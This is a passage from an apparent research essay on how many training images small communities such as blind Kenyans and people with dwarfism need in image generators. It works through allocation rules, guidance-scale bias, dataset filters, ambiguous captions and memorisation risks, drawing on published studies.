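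Pay does not fully resolve the catch-22, because blind people still have to find 400 photographs of themselves and explain each one before a model will draw them holding the right objects. Sighted people do not have to do this work. It would be fair for the companies that profit from the models to bear the whole cost, including the hours of ambassadors and ordinary members. Free labour also affects the data, because people who cannot afford to volunteer will be missing from it. The organisers of World Wide Dishes avoided professional data workers to reach older people and those from many economic backgrounds. This was a good reason to recruit through families and friends, but it does not justify leaving them unpaid, and the organisers do not claim that it does.

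The burden is heaviest for small organisations. To fill a library of 400 images, the Kenyan short-stature organisation needed two photographs for every three of its 600 or so members, while the US organisation needed one for every 19. The Kenyan organisation also had far fewer people to share the work. A small organisation probably needs at least as much money as a large one, and more time, so a contract that paid by number of members would underfund it.

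## How many images each community should have

Microsoft asked each of its three partner organisations for about 400 photographs, whatever its size. Ghosh and colleagues (2024) instead propose that the volume of data should be proportionate to a community's size but should not harm smaller communities. They give no figures. These requirements can easily conflict, because a small community's proportionate volume may be only a handful of pictures.

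### What a volume rule is for

Under-representation means having too few images for the purpose in question, and a rule about volumes could serve at least three purposes:

- It could set a group's training share, which is its share of the images from which the model learns.
- It could set the group's default share, which is its share of the pictures that the model produces when the prompt does not name the group.
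- It could secure the quality of the pictures when the prompt does name the group.

People care about the training share mostly because it affects default share and quality. The Indigenous woman from Bangladesh who saw nobody like herself in 50 pictures was complaining about default share, while the student in Ghana who requested an Ewe surgeon and got a white man operating on a sheep was complaining about quality.

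The word "representative" blurs these purposes. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces several of its meanings, including typical, proportionate and inclusive. For the prompt "a person from India", 50 pictures of villagers would be representative in the sense of typical. A set that matched the country's mix of villagers and city dwellers would be proportionate. A set with one person from each of 50 communities would be inclusive but not proportionate.

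Chasalow and Levy also describe how, in 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the idea of representativeness to the sampling method rather than the sample. A sample need not resemble the population, as long as the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. By this standard, a dataset could deliberately include many more pictures of a small group than its size warrants and still be representative.

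### Four rules and 10,000 images

Suppose a developer has room for n images and must divide them among G groups, and group g makes up a share π_g of the population. There are four obvious ways to choose n_g, the number of images for that group:

- Proportional allocation gives each group its population share: n_g = n π_g.
- Equal allocation ignores size: n_g = n / G.
- A minimum floor lifts every group that would have fewer than m images up to m. The other groups divide the rest by size: n_g = (n − km) π_g / S, where k is the number of groups at the floor and S is the combined population share of the others.
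- Tempered allocation raises each population share to a power a between 0 and 1: n_g = n π_g^a / Σ π_h^a, where the sum covers all the groups. A power of 1 gives proportional allocation and a power of 0 gives equal allocation.

Here is how the rules divide 10,000 images among groups that make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of a population.

| Rule | Group of 90% | Group of 9.9% | Group of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
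| Proportional | 9,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Tempered, a = 1/2 | 7,326 | 2,430 | 244 |
| Floor of 400 | 8,649 | 951 | 400 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |

In this example, the floor gives the smallest group 40 times as many images as proportional allocation would, while each larger group loses less than 4% of its images. The larger groups would lose more if there were more small groups. Twenty-five groups at the floor would use up all 10,000 images, and 400 for each of Kenya's 42 tribes would take 16,800.

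Tempered allocation also gives the middle group more than twice its proportional share of images, whereas the floor slightly reduces that share. A developer who worries about minorities in general might therefore prefer tempering, and one who worries mainly about very small communities might prefer a floor. Equal allocation seems hard to justify, since it gives the largest group 63% fewer images than proportional allocation would and gives a third of the dataset to a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

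All four rules need a list of groups, and the list can matter as much as the rule. Suppose the smallest group is made up of two equal organisations, and the developer counts them separately, as Microsoft did with the two organisations of people with dwarfism. Their combined total stays at 10 images under proportional allocation, but rises from 244 to about 342 under tempering, from 400 to 800 under the floor, and from 3,333 to 5,000 under equal allocation. The rules that protect small groups therefore also give a group more images if it splits, so someone has to judge which divisions reflect a real difference.

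There is no natural limit to the ways people can be divided into communities. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Borges in which the organisers of a congress of the whole world cannot decide whether one delegate stands for Norwegians, secretaries or beautiful women. Combinations of traits cause the same problem in real datasets. Setting a minimum number of images for women and another for older people does not guarantee any images of older women. In the collection of chest X-rays used for *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have only 47 to 92 images each. A generator trained on such data can do well on average but badly for people with these combinations of traits.

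### Fifty pictures from a proportional model

Now imagine a model whose default shares match the population exactly. If each picture shows one person and is an independent draw, the chance that a set of N pictures contains nobody from a group with share π is

P(nobody) = (1 − π)^N

If a group makes up 1% of the population and 50 pictures are drawn at random, the chance that none of them shows the group is 0.99^50, or about 60%. For a group that makes up one third of the population, the chance is less than two in a billion.

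The man from urban India saw no city dwellers in the pictures for his prompts, and a proportional model would almost never produce such a set. The Bangladeshi woman's complaint sounds similar, but if her community made up 1% of the country, a perfectly proportional model would leave it out of three in five sets of 50 pictures, so its absence from one set is not much evidence of disproportion. Her complaint could still be justified, but as an objection to using proportion as the standard.

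A user would have to view about 300 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one person from a group that the model depicts 1% of the time, and about 3,000 for a group it depicts 0.1% of the time. Hardly any user will look at that many. The model would be fair in the long run, but Chasalow and Levy quote a statistician's remark from 1939 that this is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

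Survey designers avoid unrepresentative random samples by fixing the number from each group in advance, but a group that makes up 1% of the population would be allotted only half an image in a set of 50. To include that group in every set, a developer has to show it at least twice as often as its share of the population warrants. In a country with a hundred such groups, this cannot be done for all of them at once, because each set has only 50 images.

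### From training share to default share

A developer who has settled on a default share still has to get the model to produce it. Matching that share in the training images may not be enough, though it was in the simplest case. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, trained an older kind of image generator on three sets of 12,000 faces, of which annotators perceived 80%, 50% or 20% as Black and the rest as white. The shares in the generated faces matched the training shares to within the margin of error.

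The output no longer matched the training data under truncation, a common setting that makes pictures look better by keeping the model close to its average face. In a model trained on a popular collection of faces, 4% of them Black, strong truncation reduced the share of Black faces in the output from 4% to zero. Annotators rated the truncated pictures as higher in quality, so a developer who tuned the model for their approval would have removed Black people from its output without changing the data.

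Current generators have a comparable setting, the guidance scale w, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. In simplified form, the model draws a picture x for a prompt y with a probability proportional to

p(x) × p(y | x)^w

Here p(x) is how likely the picture is without any prompt, and p(y | x) is the model's estimate of how well it fits the prompt. At w = 1 there is no extra guidance. Raising w favours pictures that fit the prompt better, so if the model associates the prompt more closely with the majority, the majority's share grows as w rises. Suppose a minority has 10% of the pictures at w = 1, and its pictures fit the prompt 0.8 times as well as the majority's. At w = 6 its odds are multiplied by 0.8^5, or about a third, and its share falls to about 3.5%.

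Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found this kind of drift in real models, including FLUX.2. Models that other researchers had already corrected drifted too when the guidance scale moved away from the value at which the correction had taken place. They therefore split a model's departure from a target share into two parts:

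total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

Better data can reduce the bias at the reference scale, but it does not stop the drift caused by changing the scale. Kim and colleagues reduced this drift by altering the guidance step instead.

The depth of the network can also affect the proportions a model produces. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a shallow model trained on 90% sixes and 10% nines produced the two digits in nearly those proportions, but deeper models produced an even larger share of sixes. A shallow model with about as many parameters as a deep one behaved like the small shallow model, so size was not the cause. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), changing only the settings for removing noise, such as the number of steps, could make the same trained model either reduce or amplify a bias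 in its data.

Developers can also correct the mix of images after the model has generated them, as in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026). This needs no new training data, but the model must be able to depict the people in question. When prompted for three adults in a medical setting with specified ages, genders and races, the HiDream model produced exactly that combination only about 22% of the time.

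The amount of training data is therefore a fairly weak way to control default share. A group needs enough images for the model to depict its members at all, but after that the developer's settings can easily outweigh the data. This is useful for small communities, because a developer can choose how many images each one has mainly for the sake of quality.

### How error falls with more images

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied how the make-up of a dataset affects the accuracy of predictions, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant. Their model of a group's error is

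error_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term falls as the group's own images (n_g) increase, and the second falls as the whole dataset (n) grows. The last term, δ_g, is error that no amount of data removes. The constants σ_g and τ_g measure how much each kind of data matters to the group, and the powers p and q determine how quickly the benefit diminishes.

Having two kinds of data is useful when, for example, two groups follow the same pattern but one group's values are always higher by a fixed amount. Data from either group helps the model learn the pattern, but only a group's own data helps it learn that group's fixed amount. Similarly, any picture of a classroom might help an image generator draw desks and daylight, but only pictures that show a braille device can teach it what one looks like.

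Rolf and colleagues then looked for the division of a fixed dataset that minimises the average error over the whole population. At the best division, one more image must reduce the average by the same amount whichever group it comes from, or else the developer could gain by swapping images between groups. The reduction from one more image of group g is proportional to π_g σ_g² / n_g^(p+1). Setting this equal across groups gives

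n_g proportional to (π_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If the groups differ only in size, this is tempered allocation with a power of a = 1/(p + 1), which is one half when p = 1. Any group smaller than average then gets more than a proportional number of images. So even a developer who cares only about the average person should over-represent small groups.

In the example of 10,000 images with p = 1, tempering by one half cuts 44% from the part of the average error that depends on a group's own images, compared with proportional allocation. The floor of 400 images cuts 30%. Equal allocation does no better than proportional allocation, because the large group's loss cancels out the small groups' gains.

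The formula also gives more images to groups that are harder to learn. With p = 1, a group whose σ_g² is four times as large as that of another group of the same size should get twice as many images. This might apply to people with dwarfism, because the condition has some 400 types and people's bodies differ between them.

The case for the square root itself is much weaker. When Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of their model to five real datasets, p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, which corresponds to powers between 0.98 and 0.65. At a power of two thirds, the smallest group in the example would get about 86 images. As p approaches zero, the best division approaches proportional allocation. On these figures, reducing average error justifies some extra images for a small group, but far fewer than 400. A larger number needs a different justification, such as giving priority to whichever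 group the model serves worst. If the groups are equally hard to learn, that aim leads to equal allocation.

The fits were also unstable. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of book reviews to estimate the share that a group should have in a later dataset of 40,000. Over ten trials, the estimates ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The researchers advise treating such estimates as one signal among many, but even that seems to give too much weight to estimates that vary so widely.

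They also found that the average error hardly changed over a wide middle range of allocations, while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. On skin lesions, the average rose sharply only when one age group had less than about a fifth of the images. This result may be more useful in practice, because it means a developer could often help a small group with little harm to everyone else. Giving a small group's images more weight during training also helped in some cases, but less than dividing the dataset well, and it can't help a group with no images.

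### When balance matters

Training on more images of a group does not always make a model more accurate for that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* with chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and pictures of digits. For each way of dividing people or images into two groups, they fine-tuned a model on datasets of the same size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether it had trained only on their images or on none of them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source.

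Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts its inputs. They measure this distance on a scale from 0, for groups that the model represents identically, to 1, for groups that do not overlap. For the simplest kind of fine-tuning, they prove that if the distance between two groups is at most ε, then changing the mix of data can change either group's accuracy by at most

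2ε + (the change in overall accuracy)

For example, a model that sorts digits into odd and even does not need their colour, so it can learn from red digits and do equally well on green ones. But it cannot learn which digits over 5 are odd from digits under 5.

In a more realistic test with two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Alloula and colleagues warn against using their work to justify not collecting data on marginalised groups. They tested only yes-or-no classification and coarse groups, such as white and non-white patients, so their results do not show that ethnicity in general is irrelevant.

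### From predictions to pictures

Neither Rolf and colleagues nor Alloula and colleagues studied image generators, whose task differs in ways that affect which findings carry over. A classifier that looks for signs of disease can often ignore who the patient is, but a generator asked for a person of short stature has to draw that person's proportions, so the difference between groups is part of its task. By the reasoning of Alloula and colleagues, a group's own images should matter most in such cases. They also found that training a model to bring two groups' representations closer together made it less sensitive to the balance of its data. That benefit would not be worth it for a generator, because the training could blur the features that a community wants the model to show.

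The same reasoning suggests that a community's images should show the things that look different in that community. The number of people in a community is a poor guide to how many of these images it needs. Blind Kenyans presumably don't need to supply hundreds of pictures to teach a model what a shop looks like, but they may need to for braille devices and the way a blind shopkeeper arranges her shelves.

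The idea that early images matter more than later ones probably carries over too. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needed to recognisably imitate a particular face or art style. The researchers assembled four sets of 400 people or styles, counted the training images of each person or style, and generated 1,000 pictures of each. The resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject. Even the smaller of the two training datasets held 2.3 billion image-text pairs, so 400 images were at most about one pair in six million. The number of images therefore seems to matter far more for quality than their share of the dataset.

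This is the best available support for a floor of a few hundred, but it is indirect. Verma and colleagues compared different people and styles within finished models, because training new models with more or fewer images of the same person would have cost millions of dollars. Also, one face varies much less than a community does, so the floor for a community should presumably be higher. Microsoft's figure of 400 falls within the range by coincidence.

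Quality also depends on more than the number of images. In the experiment by Maluleke and colleagues, annotators rated generated white faces higher when the model had been trained mostly on white faces, but they rated generated Black faces about the same whatever their share of the training data. The annotators also preferred white faces among the real photographs, so their ratings may partly reflect their own bias. The smallest share was 2,400 images, so the experiment provides little evidence about a group with ten.

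Over-representation also has a side effect in a generator that it does not have in a classifier. A group that makes up 4% of the training images but 0.1% of the population may appear too often when prompts don't mention it. Neyman's approach would weight each of its images by 1/40, but doing so during training might lose much of the benefit of the extra images. It seems better to caption the extra images with the group's name, so that they mainly teach the model how to respond to that name, and to adjust separately how often the group appears by default.

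### Images per member

A rule that improves a small community's pictures can burden its members, who may have to supply the images. Based on membership figures from Thieme and colleagues, three rules would divide the 1,200 images that Microsoft requested as follows. The numbers of images per member are in brackets.

| Organisation | Equal | Tempered, a = 1/2 | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stature, Kenya (600 members) | 400 (0.67) | 177 (0.30) | 65 (0.11) |
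| Vision impairment, Kenya (3,000 learners) | 400 (0.13) | 396 (0.13) | 324 (0.11) |
| Dwarfism, US (7,500 members) | 400 (0.05) | 627 (0.08) | 811 (0.11) |

Proportional allocation has the advantage that every member is asked to contribute the same amount. But it would leave the Kenyan short-stature organisation with 65 photographs, or about three for each of 20 sub-themes, which is too few to show any variety.

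These figures also depend on treating an organisation's membership as the size of its community. There are surely more than 600 people of short stature in Kenya. An organisation with money for recruitment would also get a larger share of the dataset without representing a larger population. Counting everyone with the trait would avoid this, but it brings back the problem that no organisation can speak for all of them.

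The developer, not the community, should therefore be responsible for meeting any minimum. The developer could pay photographers or license existing pictures and let the organisation choose among them, so that members would not have to produce all 400 themselves. An organisation must also remain free to contribute fewer pictures or none. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from particular groups can subject them to surveillance or bypass their consent, and a quota would make both more likely.

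### Whether both halves of the 2024 rule can hold

If the total number of images is fixed and modest, a developer cannot follow both halves of the rule literally. In a dataset of 10,000 images, a group that makes up 0.1% of the population would have a proportionate share of ten, which is almost certainly too few to depict the group well.

Collecting more images solves the problem on paper. For strict proportion to give even the smallest group m images, the dataset must contain at least

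n = m / π_min

where π_min is the smallest group's share of the population. With a floor of 400 and a smallest group of 0.1%, this comes to 400,000 images. That is far more than community organisations could collect but very little for pre-training. The 1.2 billion pairs in the first stage of Mage-Flow's training would entitle such a group to 1.2 million images, if the developer could find them, and pictures of small communities are usually scarce online. For an organisation of 600 people in a world of eight billion, the required total is about 5.3 billion images, nearly the size of LAION-5B, even if every image showed a person.

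The more practical solution is to guarantee each community that wants to take part a minimum number of training images, enough for the model to depict it well when a prompt names it. Proportion would govern the images above that minimum, so that a large group does not crowd out a mid-sized one, and would be the starting point for default shares. This departs from the letter of the rule, because a group at the minimum may have 40 times its proportionate volume, but it keeps what seems to be the purpose of both halves of it. Ghosh and colleagues themselves word the protection of small communities as a limit on proportion.

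The woman from Bangladesh would then have a good chance of getting an accurate picture if she named her community in the prompt. But if her community were 1% of the population and she asked for 50 pictures of "a woman from Bangladesh", there would still be a 60% chance that none of them would show anyone from her community. To change that, a developer would have to overrepresent small communities and decide which ones to leave out when 50 pictures could not include them all.

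## Why small communities fare worst in training data

A community of a few thousand people has few photographs online, and that alone would make a generator worse at depicting them. Filters may then discard a larger share of these photographs than of others, the settings of a finished model can make the group appear even less often, and the group's name may mean something else to most people who write captions. The people in the remaining photographs may also be easier to recognise in the model's output. Adding photographs from the community helps with some of these problems but can increase the risk of recognition.

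### Rare concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often a concept appears in training data with how well models handle it. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, most of them things like animals, objects and scenes. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which it appeared in both the caption and the picture, using software to tag the pictures. They then tested 34 models, 24 of them image generators. On average, a model's score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, n:

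score ≈ a + b log₁₀(n)

Each tenfold increase in training pairs therefore adds the same amount, b. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 helps as much as going from one million to ten million.

The formula also implies that new photographs are worth most to the groups that have the fewest. Another 400 usable pairs raise the logarithm by 1.6 for a community that has 10, but by only 0.00017, or about 9,000 times less, for one that has a million. The exact ratio means little, because the researchers left out ranges of n that contained very few concepts. Verma and colleagues, however, found a jump at a few hundred images rather than a steady rise. Both results could be right, since the average of many jumps at different points would look like a smooth line.

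This study tested only generators from 2023 or earlier. Its main score was an automatic rating of beauty, which doesn't directly measure how accurately a model depicts something, but human ratings showed a similar trend.

More recent work looks at rare combinations of familiar things. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes "prior dominance", in which a model that can draw both dolphins and thorns leaves out the thorns when asked for a thorny dolphin, because ordinary dolphins are so common in its training data. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and Liu, 2026) also attributes such failures to the strong links that models learn between objects and their usual attributes. A blind photographer is presumably such a combination, since nearly all the photographers in the training data can see.

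Jiang and colleagues correct for these links while the model is generating the picture, which requires no new data. *ADAPT* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a language model suggests a more common prompt that resembles the rare one, to be used as an intermediate step. The language model's suggestions vary, so the pictures do too. Such methods may well be enough to produce a picture of a blind woman with a camera. They are much less likely to produce a correct braille notetaker if the image model's training data contains hardly any, and then new photographs are the obvious remedy.

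### Filters that remove some groups more often

A filter changes a group's share of a dataset whenever it keeps the group's pictures at a different rate from everyone else's:

new share = old share × (group's pass rate / average pass rate)

Small differences compound over several filters. If each of three filters keeps a group's pictures at 80% of the average rate, the group's share falls by almost half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

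*Who's in and who's out?* measured how often image-caption pairs pass the CLIP filter, which discards pairs whose caption doesn't seem to match the picture. It applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs from the web dataset CommonPool and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as the dataset's creators had done. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Pairs with English text passed 48% of the time, more often than pairs with text in most other languages, especially non-Western ones.

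The researchers also ran face-recognition software on a sample and found about 11,000 pictures with a single face. There were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented.

The pattern had exceptions. Among the racial groups that the software assigned, pictures of Black people passed most often and pictures of Asian people least often. The audit could not show that CLIP was reacting to the people themselves, because some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions. The result matters more to a community than the cause, although a community can improve captions.

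*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an aesthetic filter that helped to select training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The predictor gave about 625,000 of some 1.2 billion pictures a score of 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. Captions that mention women were more likely than average to be in this top set, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The top set contained 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

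The researchers also scored pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 6,191 pictures from its department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or higher. The predictor was trained mainly on ratings from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) suggests that such scorers penalise alterations to a photograph, rather than simply favouring some kinds of people. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real photographs and changed nothing else. The LAION predictor generally scored the unaltered photograph highest, and a similar change to the background lowered the score about as much. On AI-generated faces, the same predictor had seemed strongly biased towards darker skin, so audits that use only generated pictures can be badly wrong.

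Xu's experiment changed only lightness, which is a small part of how people perceive race, but its result fits Taylor and colleagues' view that the predictor mostly measures photorealism. A filter that uses such a predictor can still remove a community's dim phone pictures, even if the score doesn't depend on who is in them.

Adding photographs does little good if they go through the same filters. If a filter passes 15% of a community's pictures, it will keep only 60 out of 400. A developer can avoid this by exempting the community's pictures, and a few hundred exemptions would have almost no effect on a dataset of a billion pictures.

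### Exaggeration of what is typical

Guidance is a setting that can shrink a minority's share of a finished model's output. Most current generators apply it by comparing what the model would draw with and without the prompt, then pushing the picture further in the direction of the difference. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures for that prompt from pictures in general.

A simplified formula shows the effect. Let O₁ be a group's odds of appearing for the prompt with no extra guidance, meaning its share divided by everyone else's. Let O₀ be its odds when there is no prompt. At guidance scale w, its odds become

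O_w = O₁ × (O₁ / O₀)^(w − 1)

Suppose that, without guidance, 30% of a model's pictures of "a person from India" would be set in a city, compared with 60% of its pictures in general. At a guidance scale of 2, the share of city pictures falls to 11%, and at 3 it falls to about 3%. Guidance favours features that are more common in pictures of Indian people than in the model's pictures generally, and city settings are less common. Real models follow the formula only loosely, but it suggests why an Indian man from a city might see only villages. It may also help explain why "a disabled person" so reliably produces a wheelchair.

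Raising the guidance scale does not always favour the majority. When Kim and colleagues raised it in Stable Diffusion 3, the largest racial group gained at a minority's expense in pictures of authors, but the reverse happened with singers and scientists. In FLUX.2, a newer model, more guidance exaggerated the real majority in 96% of their tests on mostly male occupations, but in only 40% of those on mostly female ones. The researchers attribute this to the pictures the model makes without a prompt, which appear to lean towards women, possibly because the developers had tried to rebalance the data. If they are right, an attempt to show more women in general led to fewer women in pictures of male-dominated jobs.

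A developer who adds community photographs could make the same mistake. If the photographs make blind people more common in general (O₀) but no more common in pictures of lawyers (O₁), guidance will make blind people rarer in generated pictures of lawyers. The added photographs therefore need to show community members in the roles where they are missing.

Researchers have disagreed about how much image models exaggerate gender imbalances in their training data, because the answer depends on the comparison. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training data and found similar proportions of women for "coach" but a clear difference for "firefighter". In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) measured how much further the share of women was from 50% in generated pictures than in training pictures, across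 62 occupations. The gap seemed large at first, but it shrank when they chose training captions that resembled their prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Extra distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 |

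About two thirds of the apparent exaggeration disappeared. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The captions that don't mention gender mostly accompany pictures of men, and the model learns from them what to draw when a prompt for a mechanic doesn't specify gender.

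*How I Met Your Bias* similarly warns that a comparison with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model exaggerated a bias or copied it. Kim and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by comparing one model's outputs at different guidance scales.

If every caption in a community dataset names the community, the photographs will do little to change what a model generates for the prompt "a lawyer". A developer who wants blind lawyers to appear in those images could include some pictures of them with captions that do not mention blindness.

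Developers can also shift the proportions through reward models, which are trained to predict which pictures people will prefer. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took pictures of people from particular groups and adjusted the random noise behind each one to raise its score, using prompts that did not mention race. With two common reward models, software then classified more than 80% of the pictures that originally showed Black people as showing white people. This is compatible with Xu's result, because race involves much more than the lightness of skin. Using such a reward model could undo much of the benefit of a better dataset, and adding more community photographs would not prevent this.

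### When another meaning takes over

The internet has many pictures of mythical dwarves. According to Anja Thieme, a researcher at Microsoft, this can lead image generators to give people with dwarfism pointy ears or other fantasy features. A model drew a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people operating on a sheep, probably for the same reason, since "ewe" is also the English word for a female sheep.

A model learns a word from all the pictures whose captions contain it, whichever sense of the word each caption uses. If 400 photographs of people with dwarfism are added to 100,000 fantasy pictures captioned "dwarf", they make up 0.4% of the total. The more common meaning can also dominate a model's output when both meanings are ordinary. Seshadri and colleagues found company presidents and the president of a cricket board among the training pictures for "president", but Stable Diffusion mostly drew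 national leaders, often American ones.

Ambiguous words also make the problem harder to find. *Who's in and who's out?* had to drop "black" and "white" from its analysis of captions because the words mostly described clothes.

The choice of words probably matters more here than the number of photographs. Adding photographs under an ambiguous word would help very little, while a distinctive phrase is more promising because fewer unrelated images share it. The Kenyan organisation's preferred term, "people of short stature", has no obvious connection to mythology, although few users may think to type it. "People with dwarfism" is clearer than "dwarf", but Thieme's example suggests that the fantasy meaning can still affect the images. A developer could rewrite users' prompts to use the community's term and add details of the setting, such as an office or a family kitchen.

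Training data can also show a group in only a few settings, even when the group's name is unambiguous. People with limb differences, for example, appear mostly in pictures of medicine and sport. Community photographs address this problem directly if they show other settings.

### Memorised pictures and recognisable people

If only a few pictures match a phrase, a model may learn to reproduce one of them instead of learning what they have in common. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that researchers recovered three unusual pictures from Google's Imagen, each of which appeared only once in the training data. They recovered none from Stable Diffusion, even after trying the 10,000 most unusual ones, and they thought this was because Imagen had more capacity to memorise.

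*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models memorise typical examples first. The researchers trained models on artificial strings of symbols so that they could control how rare each pattern was. The models first copied strings made of common parts, even though no string appeared twice. Models trained on images showed the same tendency. These results contradict a common theory that models memorise outliers first. According to that theory, once a model has learned the general patterns, most of its remaining errors concern unusual examples, so further training concentrates on those.

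They also found that models go through a stage of overproducing common features before they fully copy training images. If a developer stops training early to protect privacy, the model may therefore avoid copying anyone's image but still make everyone look typical.

Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They inserted small, rare features into a few medical images and trained generators on them. The generators either forgot the feature or memorised the whole image that contained it, when ideally they would have learned to draw the feature in new images. Ordinary prompts suppressed the rare feature even when it appeared repeatedly in the training data, while very unusual prompts acted as "retrieval keys" that brought back the original training image.

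If photographs of people behave in the same way, a small community could face both problems. Its members would be missing from pictures of "a teacher", but a request that names the community might return something close to a real member's photograph, because the name is the kind of unusual phrase that could trigger a near copy. Even an imperfect copy could identify someone, especially in an organisation of 600 people where many know each other.

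Adding community photographs can therefore raise or lower this risk. Ten photographs of the same person with very specific captions would probably raise it. Four hundred photographs of many different people, with shared terms in the captions, make the model more likely to learn what the pictures have in common. Removing duplicates helps too, but Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues show that it is no guarantee.

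The detailed captions that explain why a picture matters are also the most likely to make a model reproduce it. Before release, a developer could at least enter each caption as a prompt and check whether the model reproduces the original picture.

### Whether larger models will solve the problem

Image generators have improved so quickly that it is reasonable to ask whether communities need to collect anything. Larger datasets, with billions of pictures, contain more examples of even very small groups. New captioning models can describe details missing from the original alt-text, and methods such as Jiang and colleagues' can draw unusual combinations without extra data. A community might spend months building a library and then find that the next model would have solved its problem anyway.

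Larger models will probably fix some problems, such as misshapen hands on a white cane or a wheelchair with three wheels, because they are trained on plenty of data about bodies and machines in general.

Rare concepts are less likely to catch up. Under the formula that fits Udandarao and colleagues' results, the gap in score between a common concept with n₁ training pairs and a rare one with n₂ is

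b log₁₀(n₁ / n₂)

If a developer collects ten times as many pictures of everything, the scores for common and rare concepts both rise, but the gap between them stays the same. It narrows only when the common concept has little left to gain. Collecting from new sources may not change the proportions much either, since Udandarao and colleagues found that datasets collected in quite different ways had similar distributions of concepts. This argument extends a result about older models to newer ones, so it is weaker than a direct test.

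Direct evidence about newer models is mixed, and most of it concerns gender rather than small communities. Kim and colleagues tested 33 occupations and measured how far the share of women was from 50% at each model's worst guidance scale. The average distance was 32.5 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 44.3 for FLUX.2. The ranges of guidance scales differed, so the results do not prove that newer models are worse, but they provide no evidence that progress alone has made models more balanced. Similarly, wheelchairs still dominated Lichtenberg and colleagues' tests in 2026.

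Captions written by a model should help to separate people with dwarfism from mythical dwarves, because the model can describe what is in the picture. But replacing the original captions can also remove information. Nobody can see from a photograph that a surgeon is Ewe, so a new caption based on the picture alone will read only "a surgeon".

Greater scale has mixed effects on memorisation, because models trained on more data start to copy later but larger models start sooner. Scale alone does not change filters or guidance, which developers could adjust today.

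A community could therefore leave general anatomy and unusual combinations of familiar things to the developers, and focus on objects that are rare online and details that an outsider would not know how to caption.

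## What a few hundred images can change

A developer can use a few hundred pictures or ratings from a community to change an image generator's output in three ways. The developer can fine-tune the generator on the community's photographs, train a second model to filter the generator's output, or include some of the photographs as examples with a user's request. Only fine-tuning changes the generator. Filters and examples don't require access to its weights, but a filter can't supply a picture that the generator never produces, and an example helps only with the request it accompanies.

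### Fine-tuning on about 150 pictures of a country

Earlier projects adapted image generators to Japanese and Chinese culture using millions of image-text pairs. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) points out that under-represented cultures lack the resources for this approach. Nobody could check that many pictures by hand. In *SCoFT* (2024), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues tested whether a much smaller set could correct how Stable Diffusion depicts a country.

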